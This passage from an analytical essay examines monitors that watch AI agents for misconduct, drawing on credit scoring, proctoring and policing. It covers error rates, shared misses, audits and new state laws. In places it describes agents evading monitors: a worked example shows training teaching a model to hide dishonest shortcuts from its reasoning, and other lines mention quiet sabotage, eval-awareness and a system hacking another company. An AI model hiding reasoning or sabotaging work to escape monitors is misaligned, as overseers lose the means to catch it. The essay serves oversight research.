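The second check discards four or five of the bad sessions that the first caught. The company can make up for this by lowering the first monitor's threshold. Suppose the monitor now catches 97 bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. The second check would pass on about 92 bad sessions and 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewing them all would take 91 hours. Reviewers would see more of the misconduct than with a single monitor and do about a ninth of the work.

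Anthropic's classifier uses the same method, with a quick first check and a slower second one. Based on the company's figures, the second check reverses about 95% of the first check's wrong blocks and about 11% of its correct ones. Both checks use the same input, and their instructions differ only at the end, so they are far from independent. The second check still removes most false alarms, probably because it reasons before answering and the first doesn't. Anthropic measured the two checks together, so it didn't have to assume they were independent.

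### When two models make the same mistake

The 1% in the example has to be the share of the first check's wrong flags that the second check also gets wrong. A company might instead have tested its second check on ordinary harmless sessions, most of which are easy to classify. The 10,000 sessions that the first check wrongly flagged are unusually hard to classify, and the second check may well get them wrong too.

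Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 harmless sessions come from staff who test the company's security, which is legitimate work that looks like an attack. If the second check flags 90% of those and 1% of the other 8,000, 1,880 harmless sessions reach the reviewers, as in the last row of the table. The review takes ten times as long as the company planned, and only about 4% of the flags are correct.

Two models from the same company are likely to share errors like this. They have usually been trained on much of the same text by similar methods, and one may have been trained partly on the other's output. They can also lack the same information. If a manager approved an action in a meeting, neither model will find the approval in the session's records. Tools from different makers can share errors too. The AI-writing detectors in Liang's study wrongly flagged many of the same essays.

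Shared errors also reduce the benefit of using a second monitor to find what the first one missed. If both monitors examine every session, and they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the bad ones, then

share missed by both = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. If each monitor misses 10% and their misses are independent, *r* is 0 and both miss only 1 bad session in 100. At a correlation of 0.5 they both miss five or six. At 1 they miss the same ten, and the second monitor has added nothing except its cost.

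A company can lower the correlation by giving its monitors different evidence. For example, probes measure a model's internal calculations, while a reviewer reads the text of the session. Anthropic says its classifier, which never sees the agent's reasoning, can catch a harmful action even when the reasoning looks innocent. Monitors that read the reasoning can also catch harmful intentions that the action doesn't reveal, but that reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well monitors can use the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

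A human reviewer can also get different evidence by asking the employee what happened. But a reviewer who already knows that two systems flagged the session may agree with them too easily.

Random checks would help the police find crime their software had overlooked, but they can't measure misses this rare. In the example, the first monitor misses 10 bad sessions among almost 10 million unflagged ones. Reviewing 10,000 unflagged sessions at random would take 833 hours and have about a 1% chance of finding even one of the 10. The company has to plant bad sessions and record which checks miss each one, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This measures shared errors directly, but only for the kinds of misconduct somebody has thought to plant.

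## What the four histories predict for AI monitors

Companies have relied on AI monitors for about a year, so nobody knows yet how companies will treat them in the long run. Credit scoring, plagiarism and AI-writing detection, exam proctoring, and crime prediction have longer histories, which suggest five predictions about monitors. Each prediction could be wrong, and there is already some evidence against most of them.

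### Weak human checks will drive adoption

Institutions often bought a tool because the checking it replaced was poor. Instructors at the University of British Columbia liked Proctorio, even though its flags were nearly useless, because it at least showed them who was taking the exam.

Many users of Claude Code had also stopped checking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

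But companies may want the speed. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode finish about 25% more code changes, though that may be partly because the keenest developers switched first. A company might want that gain even if its staff checked every command carefully. If companies automate approvals just as quickly for work that people already review well, such as changes to live systems, then weak checking wasn't the main reason for automating.

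### Makers' error rates will look better than outsiders'

Turnitin had to qualify its false positive rate within weeks of releasing its AI-writing detector. This can happen to an honest maker, because makers naturally test a tool on the kinds of cases they had in mind when building it.

The choice of test cases also strongly affects the miss rates reported for monitors. Anthropic has published three for auto mode: 11% on the commands planted in its experiment, 17% on real mistakes by its agents, and 7% on Apollo's artificial attacks after improvements. All three may be accurate, but a seller could choose to advertise just the lowest.

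A company can also report how often its monitor flags planted misconduct without saying how often a person acts on it. If a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, later filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of the cases they see, the whole system catches 54%.

Pangram is a counterexample from the older histories, since several outside tests found false positive rates close to zero, much as the company claimed. AI companies also have a stronger reason than Turnitin had to learn how often their tools fail. Turnitin lost nothing directly when an instructor accused an honest student, but a company that monitors its own agents can lose its own data when the monitor fails. That should lead the company to report errors honestly internally, but it also needs its published figures to reassure customers and governments.

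### Review will thin as volume grows

At Iowa, instructors left most alerts unopened, and Australian Catholic University took months to reach some of its cases. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in five months were manageable. At five minutes each, reviewing ten times as many would take one person working full-time, and a hundred times as many would take ten people. A large AI company can afford ten reviewers much more easily than a university department can, so this prediction may well be wrong for the biggest companies.

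The prediction could also come true without anyone noticing. A company can raise the threshold for flagging a session, or add an automated filter that discards more flags before people see them. Its reviewers might then open every flag they receive while examining a shrinking share of the suspicious sessions.

Customers may have more trouble keeping up. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed, and tells customers to have someone compare the agent's actions with the work they wanted. Proctoring vendors likewise left instructors to review what the software flagged. A customer whose own files are at stake has more reason to check than an instructor with 150 exam recordings, but may be just as short of time.

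### Missed cases will stay unknown without a search

Lenders never learned which refused applicants would have repaid, and police forces learned little about places they didn't patrol. Some misconduct by AI agents will come to light even if monitors miss it, because it harms an outsider. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its systems had hacked into the AI start-up Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). But if an agent quietly weakened a safety experiment, there might be no victim to complain.

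Random sampling finds very little when misconduct is rare, so companies need ways to narrow the search. OpenAI has used AI judges to look through old ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain misconduct by the model. That helps with common problems, but if one conversation in 100,000 contains something serious, the method raises the odds only to about two in 100,000. It also depends on the user noticing something wrong, which is least likely with hidden misconduct, the kind that worries safety researchers most.

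### Monitors will become hard to remove

Lenders kept using an old credit score partly because loan buyers expected it. Currently, a Claude Code user can leave auto mode with a keystroke, and an administrator can disable it for a whole organisation. The program then goes back to asking for approval, which works less well once a company is used to running agents overnight, when nobody is awake to give it.

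Safety rules could make removing a monitor even harder. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of training on their most advanced models. If such a document relied on a monitor's catch rate, a bad test result would put the training run in doubt as well as the monitor, which would give staff a reason not to test the monitor too hard.

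*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the same difficulty for governments. Regulating AI too early risks entrenching policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

However, a company can replace its own monitor without persuading anyone else to switch, and OpenAI had already updated Codex's reviewer by the time Anthropic published its comparison. The practice of monitoring may therefore become entrenched without any particular monitor becoming hard to replace. That would be much less worrying than the mortgage lenders' long reliance on one version of a score.

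The table gives a test for each prediction. Outsiders could run most of these tests only if companies published more than they do now.

| Prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak human checks drive adoption | How fast companies automate approval of work that people review well | They automate it as fast as badly reviewed work |
| Makers' figures look better | Makers' and outsiders' miss rates for the same monitor and kind of case | Outsiders' rates are no worse in most comparisons |
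| Review thins with volume | Share of first-stage flags that a person opens, and minutes spent on each | Both hold steady while the number of sessions grows tenfold |
| Misses stay unknown without a search | A thorough search of old sessions that no monitor flagged | It finds almost nothing serious that the company didn't know about |
| Monitors become hard to remove | What companies do after a monitor fails a test | They stop using it, or stop the work it was guarding, without long delay |

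### How judging an AI system differs from judging a person

A company can restore an agent's session to an earlier point and run it again if it can also copy the systems the agent was using, whereas a university can't ask a student to write the same essay again as if for the first time. Agents don't always do the same thing, so one rerun isn't enough. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs from a given point, 20 reruns have a 64% chance of showing it at least once, and 60 have a 95% chance. The company can also test whether an instruction caused the misconduct by changing only that instruction and seeing whether the misconduct stops.

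Reruns and planted cases become less useful if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI discusses this problem, "eval-awareness", in its account of how it measures alignment. Even so, these tests give AI monitoring a big advantage over the older histories, in which institutions mostly argued about guilt with no way to check.

Errors also have different costs. Blocking an action makes sense when the expected harm of allowing it exceeds the expected harm of a wrong block, that is, when

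chance of misconduct > cost of a wrong block ÷ (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss).

A university that thinks punishing an honest student is nine times as bad as missing a cheater should be at least 90% sure before it acts. If wrongly blocking an action costs a programmer $5 of time and missing a harmful one destroys $50,000 of work, a monitor should block any action with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. So a monitor can be worth having even if almost everything it blocks is harmless.

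The calculation no longer holds if users get so many wrong blocks that they switch the monitor off. Some wrong flags also do more harm than a brief delay. OpenAI's monitor for its Astra models can end a conversation, and customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface generally can't resume it, so hours of an agent's work could be hard to recover. The monitor also examines actions after they have begun, so it may stop the session only after the damage is done.

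A larger difference is that the company trains the system it monitors. Students learn to evade AI-writing detectors too, but one at a time and with little information about what triggers a flag. Training can adjust a model thousands of times according to what the company rewards or penalises.

A hypothetical model takes 1,000 dishonest shortcuts during training. Its written reasoning reveals 900 of them, and the monitor flags all 900. The company penalises every flagged shortcut. Afterwards, the model still takes 90 of those 900 openly, has given up 540, and has learned to take the other 270 without any sign in its reasoning. It also still takes the 100 that were hidden from the start.

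| | Flagged | Hidden | Total | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalties | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| After the penalties | 90 | 370 | 460 | about 20% |

Misconduct has fallen by 54%, but flags have fallen by 90%, and the unchanged monitor now misses most of the misconduct that remains. This resembles the feedback loops in policing, except that here the conduct changes as well as the records.

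OpenAI says that, for this reason, it aims not to apply strong training pressure directly to a model's written reasoning. That helps, but a company that keeps revising its training until the flags stop will still tend to select models its monitor can't catch. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may learn to omit or hide their reasoning.

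One company may also build the agent, the monitor and the test. Vanderbilt could switch off Turnitin's detector without hurting a product of its own. If OpenAI's monitor finds serious misconduct by an OpenAI model, the company may have to delay the model. OpenAI did suspend access to its model for very long tasks, so a company sometimes acts against its commercial interest. An outsider can reduce the conflict of interest by keeping some test cases secret, as Apollo did with auto mode.

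### Who would contest a monitor's errors

In the older histories, people who were wrongly flagged brought about much of the reform by disputing credit reports, appealing against misconduct findings and suing the sheriff. An AI agent doesn't file a complaint when a monitor wrongly flags it, so someone else has to challenge those errors.

Users whose work a monitor blocks are the obvious candidates. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, they can read the monitor's findings, compare them with what they wanted and sometimes let the agent continue. On a phone, or when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data, they may get no detailed explanation and no way to resume. Business customers can sign up for alerts, but these give at most a category of reason, and OpenAI warns that they aren't a complete audit history. Refused borrowers in the United States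 are entitled to better reasons, though they also have more to lose.

Users will mostly complain about actions the monitor wrongly blocked, because they can see those but may never notice the misconduct it missed. A company that responded only to complaints would therefore keep loosening its monitor until something went badly wrong.

Employees are better placed to notice misses. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a new Illinois law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise AI safety concerns. But employees depend on the company for their pay and can report only what they have access to.

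Outside evaluators can deliberately look for misses. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would give them permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). The evaluators are meant to work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so they have no legal right to stay if relations with the company break down.

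Insurers would have a financial reason to care about a monitor's misses if they had to pay for the damage. In Pasco County, a risk fund for Florida's sheriffs paid the settlement, and a fund that pays often enough can charge more or demand changes. An insurer could probably use past claims to price common accidents, such as deleted files, but it would have almost no data on rare disasters.

### What the law requires so far

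California and New York already make developers of frontier models publish plans for managing severe risks. Shortly before Illinois passed its own law, the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its plan.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement starts in January 2028. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and a trivial share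 for the largest.

According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, developers' safety plans must also cover risks from models they use internally, where much of the monitoring happens. The law sets rules for publishing the audit results.

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September. One starts a process for setting standards, and the other creates a state registry and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. The registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency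 Coalition, which campaigns for such laws.

The companies' own proposals go beyond these laws in some respects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would have developers pay for a published independent review and would let the government block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that evaluators would be barred from having financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning them would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Since November, Amodei has also wanted the law to require evaluators inside companies.

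OpenAI made its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical reading by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk or who would assess it. This gap matters for monitors because even if a law requires an audit by a certain date, auditors still need an agreed way to measure how much misconduct a monitor misses.

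### Tools that caused less trouble

The four histories may exaggerate how often automated judgment leads to neglected flags and unknown errors, because all four are controversies and people write about tools that go wrong in public. Payment-card fraud detection and spam filtering are useful comparisons because both classify enormous numbers of cases and most people put up with their mistakes.

People are calm about fraud flags because wrong ones are quick to correct, not because the flags are precise. Suppose that 1,000 of a million card payments are fraudulent, and that the bank's software catches 700 of them and flags 0.5% of the honest payments. It makes about 5,000 wrong flags, or seven for every correct one. An AI-writing detector with that record would cause a scandal. But the bank can text the cardholder to ask whether they made the payment. The cardholder knows the answer and can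 reply in a few seconds, and the bank learns from the reply whether its software was right.

Cardholders also discover missed fraud, because it appears on their statements. US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, so banks and shops bear most of the loss and have good reason to track it. Spam filters get similar feedback, because users can mark spam that reaches the inbox and move good messages out of the spam folder. But nobody corrects a filter's worst error, which is to hide an important message that no one thinks to look for.

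These tools support the prediction about adoption, since no bank could have people check every payment and few users want to read all their spam. They contradict the predictions that review will decline and that misses will stay unknown, because the people affected report the mistakes. Hardly anyone could do without a spam filter now or would want to, which shows that a tool can be hard to remove simply because it is useful.

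Fraud software can do harm, as Wells Fargo's wrongly frozen accounts show. When a bank queries a payment, the customer can usually put it right at once, but some of Wells Fargo's customers waited years. The likelihood of serious trouble seems to depend more on how quickly someone who knows the truth can correct an error than on how many errors the software makes.

This suggests making separate predictions for different kinds of monitor. Auto mode is more like a card payment, since the user often knows whether they wanted the command and will probably notice if their files disappear. A monitor looking for quiet sabotage inside an AI company is closer to exam proctoring or crime prediction, because nobody can be relied on to report a miss. The gloomier predictions should hold more often for sabotage monitors.

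Two familiar successes are also a selected sample. A fairer test would be to list every automated judgment tool that a group of institutions adopted in a given year and follow them all, including the ones nobody wrote about.

### Whether audits would help

On the optimistic reading, the older institutions did badly mainly because they couldn't find out when they were wrong. AI companies can plant cases, rerun sessions and fix a monitor in weeks, as Anthropic did with Apollo's help. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission published its study of errors in credit reports 43 years after Congress first regulated them. Monitors' false alarms also harm fewer people, so companies can set monitors to be cautious. And the advances that improve models can also improve monitors.

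On the sceptical reading, a monitor can lead to more undetected misconduct, because people take more risks once they have a safeguard. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions without a monitor, and 10 contain serious misconduct. It then installs a monitor that catches 90% of such cases, feels safer, and runs 20 million sessions. At the same rate of misconduct, 200 sessions go wrong and the monitor misses 20, twice as many as went undetected without it. Ben Green made a similar argument about human oversight.

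Outside audits might not solve this. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. Organisations then made themselves easy to audit. Audits became rituals that reassured people whether or not the work was good, and when one failed, people usually asked for more auditing.

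The Illinois law is open to this objection. According to Akerman, its auditors check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A company that promises to monitor every internal session and does so could pass even if its monitor misses half the misconduct, and a company that promises less could pass more easily.

Supporters of auditing compare it with accountancy, where a firm's reputation is at stake. Transparency Coalition gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came out. But everyone could see that Enron had run out of money. An auditor who approves a bad monitor may never be exposed by such a visible failure. Independence could also be a problem, because there are few experts and they move between employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its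 advisers OpenAI.

Power's argument is strongest against audits of paperwork. It is much weaker against audits in which the auditors plant misconduct of their own choosing and publish how much of it reaches a person who acts on it, because a company can't pass that test by keeping good records. Rein and Kaufman did something fairly close to this when they spent three weeks looking for ways around OpenAI's monitors, but OpenAI had agreed to the test. The Illinois audits will be compulsory, and the first published results should show whether the auditors tested any monitors or only read the policies.
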